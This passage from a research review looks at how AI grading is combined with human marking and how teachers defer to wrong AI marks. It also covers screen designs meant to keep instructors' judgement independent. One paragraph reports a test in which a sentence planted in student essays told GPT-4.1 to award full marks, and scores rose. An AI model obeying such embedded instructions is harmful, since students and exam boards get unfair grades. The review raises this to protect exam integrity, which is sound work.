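so its spread is *s*√((1 + *r*)/2). If each grader's errors have a spread of 6 marks, the average has a spread of about 4.2 when the errors are unrelated (*r* = 0) and 5.2 when *r* = 0.5. When *r* = 1, the spread is still 6 and the second mark adds nothing.

Showing one grader the other's mark raises the correlation between their errors. Suppose the instructor's and the AI's errors start out unrelated, and the instructor then moves halfway to the AI's score. The instructor's revised mark is then the average of the two original scores, with a spread of 4.2. If an exams office averages the revised mark with the AI's score as though the two were independent, the AI counts for three-quarters of the grade and the spread rises to 4.7. The errors in the revised mark and the AI's score have a correlation of 0.71, so the graders seem to agree closely,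 but this is partly because both marks include the AI's score.

An instructor and an AI who grade separately may still make the same errors, because a misleading essay can mislead both. Some evidence from medicine suggests that human and AI errors differ enough for combining their judgments to help. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which humans and AI made systematically different errors that cancelled out.

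Averaging the AI's mark with the instructor's only halves the effect of a constant shift or bunching in the AI's marks. If the AI is four marks too generous, the average is two marks too generous. If the AI bunches marks together, the best students still lose marks.

### Settling large gaps with a third person

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of independent judgement against AI advice. It used ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. None involved grading. In the independent method, a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method by pairing people's decisions made without AI, then compared the results with decisions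 people made with AI advice.

The independent method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. People who disagreed with the AI tended to keep their own answer, and switched only 34% of the time when the AI was correct. The tiebreaker, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with a correct AI 71% of the time.

However, when the AI disagreed with the first person and was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who received the same bad advice rejected it 80% of the time. People often make mistakes on the same cases as an AI. The independent method was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If those two differences stayed fixed, the methods would be equally accurate when the AI was right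 about 53% of the time. The tiebreaker also adds work, since the first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

When a person and an AI grade the same work separately, the workflow needs a rule for how large a gap calls for a third person. In *A Hult Professor Experiments with AI to Improve Grading*, the business-school professor Michael de la Maza describes a five-point rule. A course assistant and Llama 3.3 separately grade the work of about 60 students, and de la Maza settles any difference of more than five points. The two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.6. De la Maza estimates that the system saves over half of the professor's grading time, but the assistant still grades everything. De la Maza does not report how often the grades differed by more than five points or how often each grader proved right.

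A gap rule can treat strong and weak students differently when the AI's marks fall in a narrow range. In the UK bioscience essays, human marks of 80 and 50 corresponded to AI marks of about 67 and 66. With a limit of 15 marks, another person would read the weak essay because its gap is about 16. The strong essay has a gap of about 13, so it would receive the average of the two marks, about 73.5.

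### The proposal for Estonia's national exams

Some testing programmes already combine a human rating and a machine score in the result they report (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*). Estonia, which is moving its school-leaving exams onto computers, could adopt a similar arrangement for essays. Two people now mark each upper-secondary essay without seeing each other's score, and the student receives the average. If the scores differ by more than 30%, a third person reviews the essay. Third reviews were needed for 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. Students made 96 appeals in 2024, and 60% of them raised the score.

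Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) propose two designs in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*. One keeps the present structure but replaces one of the two markers with a machine, and a human moderator resolves large gaps between their marks. In the other, the AI scores the essays first so that human assessors can concentrate on borderline cases and disagreements. Before either design is used, experts would mark a separate set of essays, and the exam board would use those marks to choose the best model for each criterion and correct scores that are consistently too high or too low. A person would make the final decision in both designs, in line with the EU's AI Act. In England, the exams regulator, Ofqual, decides whether a machine may replace a marker.

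Replacing one of the two human markers with an AI could nearly halve the number of human readings. In 2024 the first two markings and the third reviews came to about 16,000 readings. With one human marker per essay and the same rate of third reviews, the total would be about 8,300. That rate would probably rise if the AI disagreed with human markers more often than they disagree with each other.

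Karjus and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,545 trial exam essays, which markers scored out of 27. The best model's scores differed from the human average by a mean of 2.66 points for year 9 and 3.35 for year 12. GPT-4.1 scored year 12 essays 4.68 points too high. If the 30% limit refers to the full scale, it equals 8.1 points, so an error that large would usually pass without a third review and add 2.34 points to a student's average. The design therefore needs the correction on expert-marked essays.

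The same limit could let cheating go unreviewed. When the researchers inserted a sentence telling GPT-4.1 to award full marks into 100 essays, the scores rose by an average of 6.43 points. A human marker would probably notice such a sentence, but the gap in scores might be too small to trigger a review, so the marker needs a way to report the essay directly.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) also supports using a machine as one marker. It reports that an LLM could replace a human rater on 91 of 103 criteria in a test of critical online reasoning. However, the standard was agreement within the group of raters, and the researchers tried many combinations of model and prompt. An exam board that has to choose one combination in advance should expect a less favourable result.

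### Using the AI to check finished marking

An AI can also check marking without contributing to the grade. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac, 2025) tried this on 70 handwritten exams, each with six questions. An instructor and two teaching assistants had divided the questions among themselves. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old, graded each exam 100 times, and the researchers averaged the results.

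To find outliers, the researchers subtracted the human's total from the AI's for each exam. They calculated the average difference and set limits 1.96 standard deviations above and below it. Exams whose difference falls outside these limits are candidates for re-marking. For example, if the AI's totals average half a point higher than the instructor's and the standard deviation is one point, the limits are −1.46 and 2.46.

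If the differences follow a bell curve, this rule flags about 5% of exams, or three or four out of 70, however good or bad the marking is. A careless marker makes the differences more variable, which widens the limits and hides some of the errors. An instructor who is equally harsh to everyone changes only the average difference, so no exam stands out. A department could catch uniform harshness by comparing the average difference across markers or by setting a fixed limit in advance.

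The flags are only as reliable as the AI's own marking. With model answers in the prompt, the correlation between human and AI scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, depending on the question and the model. Where the correlation is low, many flags will point to the AI's mistakes and waste the re-marker's time. Olivos and colleagues only identified outliers and did not test how often re-marking would have improved a grade.

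*Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) proposes a similar check on individual questions, with large gaps referred to another person, such as a more senior academic. The check only works if the AI marks without seeing the human's score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave an AI judge a random earlier score, presented as genuine, and found that it compromised the judge's independence. The researchers also labelled the work as a revision, so the score may not account for the whole effect. The person who re-marks a flagged exam should not see the earlier scores either, because knowing that the instructor gave an essay 74 and the AI gave it 62 would make it hard to mark independently.

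## What instructors do when the AI's suggested score is wrong

When an instructor sees the AI's suggested score before deciding, a wrong score does no harm if the instructor notices and corrects it. Few researchers have tested how often teachers do this. The best evidence is the experiment on the AI label, published in June 2026 and described by Monash Business School, in which Greek teachers reviewed a mark that was always wrong.

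### Automation bias, anchoring and distrust

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Mosier and colleagues' standard definition, quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, is the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term covers both commission errors (acting on a wrong output) and omission errors (missing a problem because the system did not flag it).

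An instructor who accepts a suggested score of four for an essay that deserves a five makes a commission error. An instructor makes an omission error by missing a problem because the AI didn't flag it. For example, the AI might score an essay without warning that the scan is missing a page, and an instructor who would normally have noticed doesn't look because there is no warning. Omission errors are harder to study in grading because the screen shows nothing to accept or reject.

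Omission errors may be at least as common as commission errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both, using software that warns prescribers about unsafe prescriptions. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no software. With faulty software, they made 13.5% more omission errors than commission errors, but the difference was statistically significant only when the tasks were simple and included interruptions. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, so participants were right to pay attention to them.

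Some recent work uses the term "automation bias" more loosely. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define it as over-reliance on automated recommendations, which makes it hard to separate from anchoring. Anchoring is the tendency for a number someone has already seen to pull their later judgement towards it, whoever supplied the number. An anchored instructor may read the whole script, disagree with a suggested 5, and settle on 6.5 where they would have given 8 unaided. A colleague's 5 could have the same effect. Automation bias depends on the source being a machine, so an experiment can separate the two by showing instructors the same number and varying whether they are told it came from a machine or a person.

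Instructors who distrust the AI may make a different mistake and override suggested scores that were right. This would be a case of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, often after seeing it make an error. The veterinary radiologists who kept most of their diagnoses when a more accurate AI disagreed under-used its advice in this way. An instructor who makes this mistake can also accept a wrong score the same afternoon.

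### The Greek teacher experiment

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) randomly assigned 1,339 schoolteachers to four versions of an online survey. Each teacher saw one student exercise from their own field, such as mathematics, science or Ancient Greek. The exercise had five answers, with a list showing whether each was correct, and had already been given a mark of 5 out of 10.

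In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was three points too low. In the lenient version, only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was three points too high. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an AI grading system had. The researchers had chosen it themselves, after checking that ChatGPT-4o made similar grading errors. Because the work and the mark were the same under both labels, any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from what the teachers believed about the mark's source.

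The teachers then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved. The main outcome, the "grading fairness gap", is the distance between that mark and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0. The table gives the average gap in each group. The adjusted difference controls for the teacher's subject, county and personal characteristics.

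| The first mark of 5 was | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague named | Average gap, AI named | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed an AI had given it ended up further from the fair mark. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*P* = 0.003). Goulas and colleagues report a 22% larger gap, dividing the adjusted difference of 0.300 by 1.384. The plain averages differ by only 0.200, or 14%. Adjusting for subject and county raises the difference to 0.264, and adding the teachers' characteristics brings it to 0.300. Such adjustments are legitimate in a randomised experiment, but the size of the effect is less certain than the 22% figure suggests.

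When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but this estimate is much less precise. Its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, in either direction. Goulas and colleagues also fitted one model to all the data and found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks. A rough comparison of the two separate estimates gives weaker evidence of this, since the difference is 0.41 points with a standard error of about 0.28 if the estimates are independent. The evidence that teachers defer to a harsh AI mark is therefore stronger than the evidence that they treat harsh and lenient AI marks differently.

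The experiment's preregistration does not help with the second point. In *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned to compare 300 teachers who saw a human initial grader with 300 who saw an AI. The public entry does not mention harsh and lenient versions. Its main outcome was how close teachers stayed to the initial grader's mark. For harsh marks, this is almost the same as the published measure, because any mark between 5 and 8 that is closer to 5 is further from 8.

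### Most of the error survived under either label

Teachers' final marks were far from the fair mark even without the AI label, which made a modest difference. The first mark was wrong by three points. When teachers thought it came from a colleague, their final marks were still off by an average of 1.38 points in the harsh version and 1.93 points in the lenient one, or 46% and 64% of the original error. With the AI label, the remaining error for harsh marks rose to 53%.

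If no teacher gave more than 8, the student who deserved an 8 received about 6.6 on average, 1.4 points too low, when the teacher thought a colleague had marked the work, and about 6.4 when the teacher thought an AI had. Replacing the AI with a human first marker would have raised that student's score by about 0.2 points, or perhaps 0.3 after adjustment, so most of the shortfall would have remained.

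Anchoring is the most likely explanation for much of that loss, but the experiment can't confirm it because every group saw a 5 before grading the exercise. Some teachers may have thought the five answers deserved unequal weight, or given credit for a partly correct answer. In the lenient version, some may have been reluctant to give any student a 2. Any of these would leave a gap even if the 5 had no influence. Goulas and colleagues moved the fair mark up and down by a point and still found an effect of the AI label, but this doesn't show how teachers would have graded without a suggestion.

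The averages also don't show what individual teachers did. A gap of 1.58 could mean that 53% of teachers left the 5 unchanged and the rest gave the full 8, or that nearly everyone raised the mark to about 6.4. Monash Business School describes the teachers as less likely to correct a harsh AI mark, which fits the first pattern better, but the published outcome is the size of the gap, not the number of corrections. In a university's records, the first pattern would appear as about half the AI's scores accepted unchanged. The second would appear as nearly every score overridden, even though about half the error remained in each grade.

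### Which teachers deferred to the AI

The AI label had a larger effect on harsh marks among teachers younger than 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their technological skills highly (0.49). The effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological skills lower. It did not differ significantly between men (0.39) and women (0.26).

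The data are too weak to show that technology enthusiasts make the worst reviewers, though Monash comes close to saying so in its account. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups don't differ significantly from each other. Goulas and colleagues tested the differences directly, found overlapping confidence intervals for some of them, including age, and advise caution. The label "low technological literacy" is also misleading. Teachers rated themselves from −5 to 5 and the median was 4, so the lower group probably includes many people who are comfortable with computers.

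The humanities result is consistent with people relying more on an algorithm when the marking criteria are open to interpretation. But the humanities teachers had the same kind of checklist as everyone else, so their task was not obviously more ambiguous. They may have carried over habits from ordinary marking, or the difference may be chance.

### Why a harsh mark might seem credible

After entering their marks, the teachers rated the first grader's ability, intentions, fairness, sense of responsibility and understanding of the work. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They multiplied the label's effect on each rating by that rating's association with the gap. For harsh marks, the path through perceived ability was 0.218 points, or 73% of the adjusted effect, and the path through responsibility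 was 0.143 points, or 47%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because they estimated each path separately and the ratings overlap.

Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the three researchers, explained the result to Monash: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." This is plausible, since people may assume that a lenient grader missed something and a strict one read carefully. The mediation analysis supports this explanation only weakly. Teachers rated the grader after marking, so a teacher who had left the 5 unchanged might have rated it as competent to justify that decision.

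The analysis is also inconsistent. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions of the experiment. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, the path through ability can be positive only if teachers who thought less of the grader left larger gaps, which is the reverse of the proposed explanation. Elsewhere, the paper says that the AI label went with higher perceived ability in the harsh version, which would fit the explanation but contradict the reported ratings. The label's effect on teachers' marks doesn't depend on which account is right, but the reason for that effect remains unclear.

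In the lenient version, all five paths were negative. Teachers thought less of the AI, and lower opinions of it were associated with fuller correction of its generous mark. But the paths together showed no detectable overall effect, so they are weak evidence that distrust of the AI made the final marks fairer.

The teachers' distrust of AI did not protect students from the harsh marks. On the same scale from −5 to 5, teachers averaged −1.03 for willingness to let an AI grade and −1.33 for whether it would be ethical. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou said in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Similarly, in a pilot study of mostly nurses, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants trusted wrong recommendations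 less on average but still accepted half of them.

A school learns little about its reviewers by asking whether they trust the AI. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), a classroom pilot in the Puget Sound region of the United States, teachers valued the AI's written feedback, questioned the reliability of its scores and did not treat its output as final. They were volunteers, and some did not complete the closing survey. More importantly, teachers can doubt the scores in general without finding the ones that are wrong.

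### How far the result carries over to real grading

The task was unusually easy because teachers could find the fair mark by counting the correct answers and doubling the total. Each teacher gave one mark under the AI or colleague label, no student received it, and the median time for the whole survey was 7.2 minutes. Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to catch subtle ones. But they also acknowledge that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue in real grading could either increase reliance on the AI or prompt more independent judgement, so the more cautious reading is better.

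Essay grading is ambiguous. No checklist shows that an essay deserves an 8, so an instructor has less evidence that a suggested 5 is wrong and may defer to the AI. But the instructor has to read the essay to judge it, and may form an opinion strong enough to reject the AI's score. The survey let teachers respond without reading an essay.

Teachers in the survey answered a hypothetical question in return for a €0.50 donation to charity, so they had little reason to work out the right mark. An instructor who will see the student next week has more reason to do so. But in many departments, instructors can accept a score with one click and have to write a reason if they change it, and the survey didn't include that extra work. It also left out what teachers know about their students. About three in four of the comments that expressed reservations about AI grading concerned individual circumstances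 such as illness or family problems, and the experiment could not test whether such knowledge makes a teacher more likely to intervene.

A pathology experiment gives some idea of how time pressure affects people reviewing AI suggestions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half the images with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

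In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert crossed that line to agree with the AI. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and made a correct judgement wrong in the other 38, or about 7% of all assisted estimates. The 7% understates how easily a wrong AI estimate misled an expert, since the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right. Some of the 38 would probably have happened without AI, because people asked the same question two weeks apart do not always give the same answer. No group repeated the task unaided, so it is unclear how many. With the AI's help, the experts' mean error still fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

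These reversals were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 each, but the errors were larger with it, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4. If grading works the same way, a tired instructor might be swayed by wrong scores no more often than a fresh one, but move further towards them. Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to be sure, and a ten-second timer is a poor substitute for the fatigue of grading 150 essays in a week. Experts with more years of practice relied on the AI less, whereas Goulas and colleagues found no significant variation with teaching experience.

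An instructor who works with the same AI all term can learn to watch for its repeated errors, such as marking unusual arguments too low. But a long run of good scores may also lead the instructor to stop checking. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

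Those drops are far larger than any effect of the AI label among the Greek teachers, but the figures measure different things, since Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, while Goulas and colleagues compared two labels on the same wrong mark. All the radiologists also saw the opening run of correct suggestions, so the experiment does not isolate that run's effect. The error rate in the radiology experiment was also high, at 12 in 40. When errors are rarer, reviewers may find it harder to stay alert for them, or may trust the system more because it is more reliable.

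### Two follow-up trials without results

Two later trials should fill some of these gaps. The first, by the same three researchers, is the AEA RCT Registry trial that varies whether teachers see an AI's grade and the reason for it. The researchers hoped to recruit 1,500 teachers, 500 in each of three groups, and planned to finish by the end of January 2026. The control group would show how teachers mark without a suggestion, which the Greek experiment needed to measure anchoring. Some of the AI's suggestions are correct, so the trial can also test whether teachers leave correct scores unchanged.

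*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a larger trial, planned for January to July 2026, with 3,000 teachers and real handwritten student work. A third of the teachers mark without AI, a third can consult an ordinary chatbot, and a third have an assistant that the researchers set up to give either fair or harsh guidance. The researchers also vary the student's name on the script to see whether AI reduces or increases any bias linked to the name. No assistant is set up to be lenient, so the trial cannot show whether teachers treat generous and harsh AI guidance differently.

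Neither trial appears to have published results by early December 2026. In August, Monash still described research on whether AI changes teachers' grading biases as a future project. The trials' results would not show what happens over a long batch of marking, since the first trial uses a nine-minute survey and the second gives each teacher a single script.

### How many errors survive a review

A department that wants to know what review achieves needs two rates: how often reviewers fix a wrong score, and how often they spoil a right one. Suppose an AI scores 200 scripts and gets 20 of them wrong. Reviewers fix 60% of the wrong scores, which is 12, and leave 8. They also change 2% of the 180 right scores for the worse, which adds 3.6 errors on average. About 12 wrong grades remain:

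errors left = 20 × (1 − 0.60) + 180 × 0.02 = 8 + 3.6 = 11.6.

Reviewers who catch 60% of the AI's errors have therefore reduced the total by only 42%. These rates are invented. The Greek experiment cannot supply them because every first mark in it was wrong, so no teacher could change a correct mark to a wrong one. The table shows how the number of errors left among the 200 scripts changes with each rate.

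| Wrong scores fixed | No right scores spoiled | 2% spoiled | 5% spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 | 17.6 | 23 |
| 60% | 8 | 11.6 | 17 |
| 90% | 2 | 5.6 | 11 |

In the worst case shown, reviewers leave more errors than the 20 they started with. Most of the AI's scores are right, so changing even a small share of those to wrong ones can outweigh the corrections. For the same reason, review becomes less useful as the AI improves, unless the reviewers improve too. If reviewers have a 60% chance of fixing a wrong score and a 2% chance of making a right one wrong, review reduces errors only when the AI gets more than about 3.2% of scores wrong, or at least seven scripts out of 200. If a better AI made only four errors in 200 scripts, the same reviewers would on average fix 2.4 and introduce 3.9, leaving 5.5.

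This arithmetic treats all errors as equal, which can be unfair to reviewers. An instructor who wrongly changes a 7 to a 6 does less damage than an AI that invents a missing answer, so review may be worthwhile even when it slightly increases the number of errors. Counting can also overstate how much reviewers fix when they correct scores only partway. Suppose all 20 wrong scores are three points too low, for a total of 60 lost points. If instructors raise every score but leave 53% of the error, as in the Greek experiment's harsh AI group, students still lose about 32 points, even though the log would list all 20 scores as overridden.

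The number of overrides also doesn't show how well the review went. In the original example, the department would see about 16 changed scores, of which 12 were improvements. It would see the same number if reviewers had fixed 16 errors and introduced none, leaving 4 wrong grades, or if they had fixed 6 and introduced 10, leaving 24. Grading an audit sample blind can distinguish these cases, provided the sample includes scripts whose scores the reviewers left unchanged.

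## Screen designs that aim to keep the instructor's judgement independent

The Greek teachers who saw a mark that was three points wrong left about half the error in place, whether they thought a colleague or an AI had given it. Grading software can change whether an instructor sees a suggested mark, when it appears, and how much work it takes to disagree with it. Researchers have tested few of these designs on grading.

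| Design | Intended effect | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the AI's score until the instructor enters one | The instructor judges the work before seeing the AI's number | Essay grading, without a comparison group; choices about meals |
| Leaving the grade box empty | The instructor has to work out the number | Decisions about emergency calls |
| Linking each judgement to a passage | Checking takes less effort | Research on AI answers; AI-detection reports on student writing |
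| Showing the AI's confidence | The instructor looks harder at doubtful scores | Mathematics grading by 14 teachers |
| Showing reasons in stages | The instructor can find the step that went wrong | Mathematics grading by the same 14 teachers |
| Requiring a reason for acceptance | Accepting takes as much effort as overriding | None from grading |
| Seeding scripts with known marks | The department learns how many errors reviewers catch | Exam boards' checks on human markers |

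### Cognitive forcing functions

Several of these designs come from research on cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick judgement and push the person to think it through. In medicine they include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a requirement to rule out an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI advised them, but it misidentified the ingredient to replace in a quarter of the questions.

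In the ordinary designs, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the advice, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
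| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people using the designs must have benefited less from correct advice. The averages imply that they were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes this drawback. In grading, a forcing design might therefore protect students from the AI's worst errors without making the average grade more accurate.

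The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people choose before they see the AI's answer over a 30-second delay. A 30-second delay on each of 200 essays adds 100 minutes to an instructor's grading, unless the instructor reads the essay during the delay.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. Average trust in the AI and willingness to use the system did not fall significantly. But people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so satisfaction is a poor way to judge a grading tool. In the trial of CoGrader, Chen and colleagues asked instructors to rate the efficiency and reliability of each step. Favourable ratings do not show that the instructors caught wrong scores.

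Forcing may also help some reviewers more than others. Buçinca and colleagues found that people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, gained more than others at giving the complete answer, including the replacement ingredient. Both groups gained about equally at the simpler task of spotting which ingredient to remove.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What* cites research suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse. A department therefore can't assume that a design that worked for decisions about meals will work for grading essays.

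### Withholding the score or leaving the grade box empty

The software can show the essay and the rubric but hide the AI's score until the instructor enters a mark. It should log that first mark so the department can calculate how much weight the instructor gave the AI's score. But entering any number reveals the AI's score, so an instructor in a hurry can enter a four for every essay and then adopt the AI's score.

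The essay graders in Xiao and colleagues' study worked in this order, and their marks improved after they saw the AI's. But no group saw the AI's marks from the start, so the experiment does not show how withholding them affected the result. The comparison of the two orders among veterinary radiologists is more direct, but it was small and did not involve grading.

If the grade box is empty but the AI's score appears next to it, the instructor has to type a number instead of clicking "accept". This takes a little more effort, but the AI's score is still there as an anchor. If the software shows only the AI's findings, the instructor has no number to copy. For the history essay, it might show that the student cites five sources without weighing them against each other, and leave the instructor to decide whether that deserves a four or a five. The feedback tool FeedbackWriter similarly leaves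 its comment boxes empty.

The best support for showing findings alone comes from an experiment on emergency calls, described in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and contacting the police. Some received advice from an AI that was biased against African-American and Muslim men. According to MIT's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, the advice either told participants what to do or only flagged a risk of violence. Participants followed biased instructions closely, but were more likely to make unbiased decisions when they saw only flags.

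Like a flag, a rubric finding leaves the decision open. But a list of six faults and no strengths still suggests a low grade, so removing the number does not remove the AI's influence. This format may also suit some instructors better than others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that people with a high need for cognition benefit more from explanations without a recommendation.

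### Linking each judgement to a passage

When an instructor clicks on a reason for a score, the software can highlight the sentences that reason is based on. This should help because people are more likely to check an AI's claim when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* reports that in five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes research in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong AI suggestions, while clickable sources had a more balanced effect.

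Links work less well for claims that something is missing. If the AI's feedback is that the history essay never weighs its sources against each other, there is no passage to highlight. The instructor in the original example overrode that score after finding a paragraph that the AI had overlooked and so could not have linked to.

Highlighting can also make a doubtful claim look better supported. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, tested this with reports from an AI detector, software that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. All 214 university teachers graded the same Chinese course paper on online education, without a suggested score, after seeing a fictitious report that put its "AI content" at either 7% or 87%. For half of them, four ordinary, formulaic sentences appeared in red and were presented as needing review. The table shows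 the average score out of 100.

| Reported "AI content" | No highlighting | Four sentences in red |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% | 60.6 | 51.6 |

Without highlighting, the paper scored 12.7 points lower when the reported figure was 87% than when it was 7%. Highlighting lowered the score by another 9.0 points at 87% but made no significant difference at 7%. Ratings of the paper's logical structure also fell, although its argument was the same in every version.

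The teachers were more likely reacting to what the number 87 meant than anchoring on it. Du and colleagues interpret the result partly as anchoring, but that would have raised the scores. Some teachers may have deliberately marked down a paper they believed the student had not written, which is different from misjudging its quality. The experiment also did not test a suspicion raised by a colleague, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the source being a machine.

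The contrast between 7% and 87% was extreme, and the teachers graded only one paper, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary marking. The result is still a concern for grading software, which often puts a verdict next to highlighted text. Du and colleagues recommend that teachers judge a paper's quality before opening the detector's report and that reports use neutral wording, but they did not test either change.

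### Showing confidence and giving reasons in stages

Instructors can use a confidence label to decide which scores to doubt if the label is accurate, and that depends on how the software computes it. In the meal experiment, adding the AI's confidence to its explanation made no significant difference. Wording may matter. Welzel and Vincent cite a study in which people were less likely to over-rely on wrong answers containing phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depended on the phrasing.

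In *Smarter Together*, Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) tested confidence labels and two kinds of explanation on actual grading. Their system, TC-MAG, uses six LLM agents to mark short answers in primary-school mathematics. The agents pick out the relevant marking guidelines, write a rubric, mark the answer twice, settle disagreements and label the result as high or low confidence. On four-mark questions, the system's QWK with the reference marks was 0.96, compared with 0.79 for teachers marking as part of their normal duties.

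Fourteen teachers then used TC-MAG to mark 32 answers in two timed blocks, one for each kind of explanation. For each answer, they chose to mark it themselves or to see the AI's mark, which they could keep or change. The staged explanation set out the guidelines, the rubric and the reason for each step's mark. For example, it might show that a student earned three of four marks because every calculation was right but the final answer lacked a dollar sign. The summarised explanation gave the same reasoning in a short paragraph.

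| Explanation | AI's confidence | Wrong AI marks changed | Right AI marks changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | High | 57% | 5% |
| Staged | Low | 62% | 14% |
| Summarised | High | 64% | 13% |
| Summarised | Low | 69% | 36% |

The percentages cover only the cases in which a teacher chose to see the AI's mark. Staged explanations did not help teachers catch more errors, but with them teachers changed fewer marks that were already right. One teacher's comment suggests a reason for both results. This teacher thought the AI's mark was likely to be correct because the AI was using the correct rubric and guideline. Another teacher valued the steps as a record to show parents who appeal a mark.

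The confidence label did little to help teachers find errors. When the explanation was staged, they changed 57% of wrong marks labelled high confidence and 62% of those labelled low. In the same condition, they submitted the AI's mark unchanged for 84% of all high-confidence answers and 48% of low-confidence ones. But low-confidence marks were also more often wrong, so the label may not have caused the whole difference.

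Summaries were quicker than staged reasons on one- and two-mark questions. On longer questions, teachers who opened the AI's mark and then changed it took 15 to 20 seconds more with a summary. Teachers reported about the same workload with both.

### What the likelihood ratios mean

Uma and colleagues summarise the comparison with likelihood ratios of 11.5 for staged explanations and 4.6 for summaries. The ratio is

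LR+ = (share of wrong AI marks that teachers change) / (share of right AI marks that teachers change).

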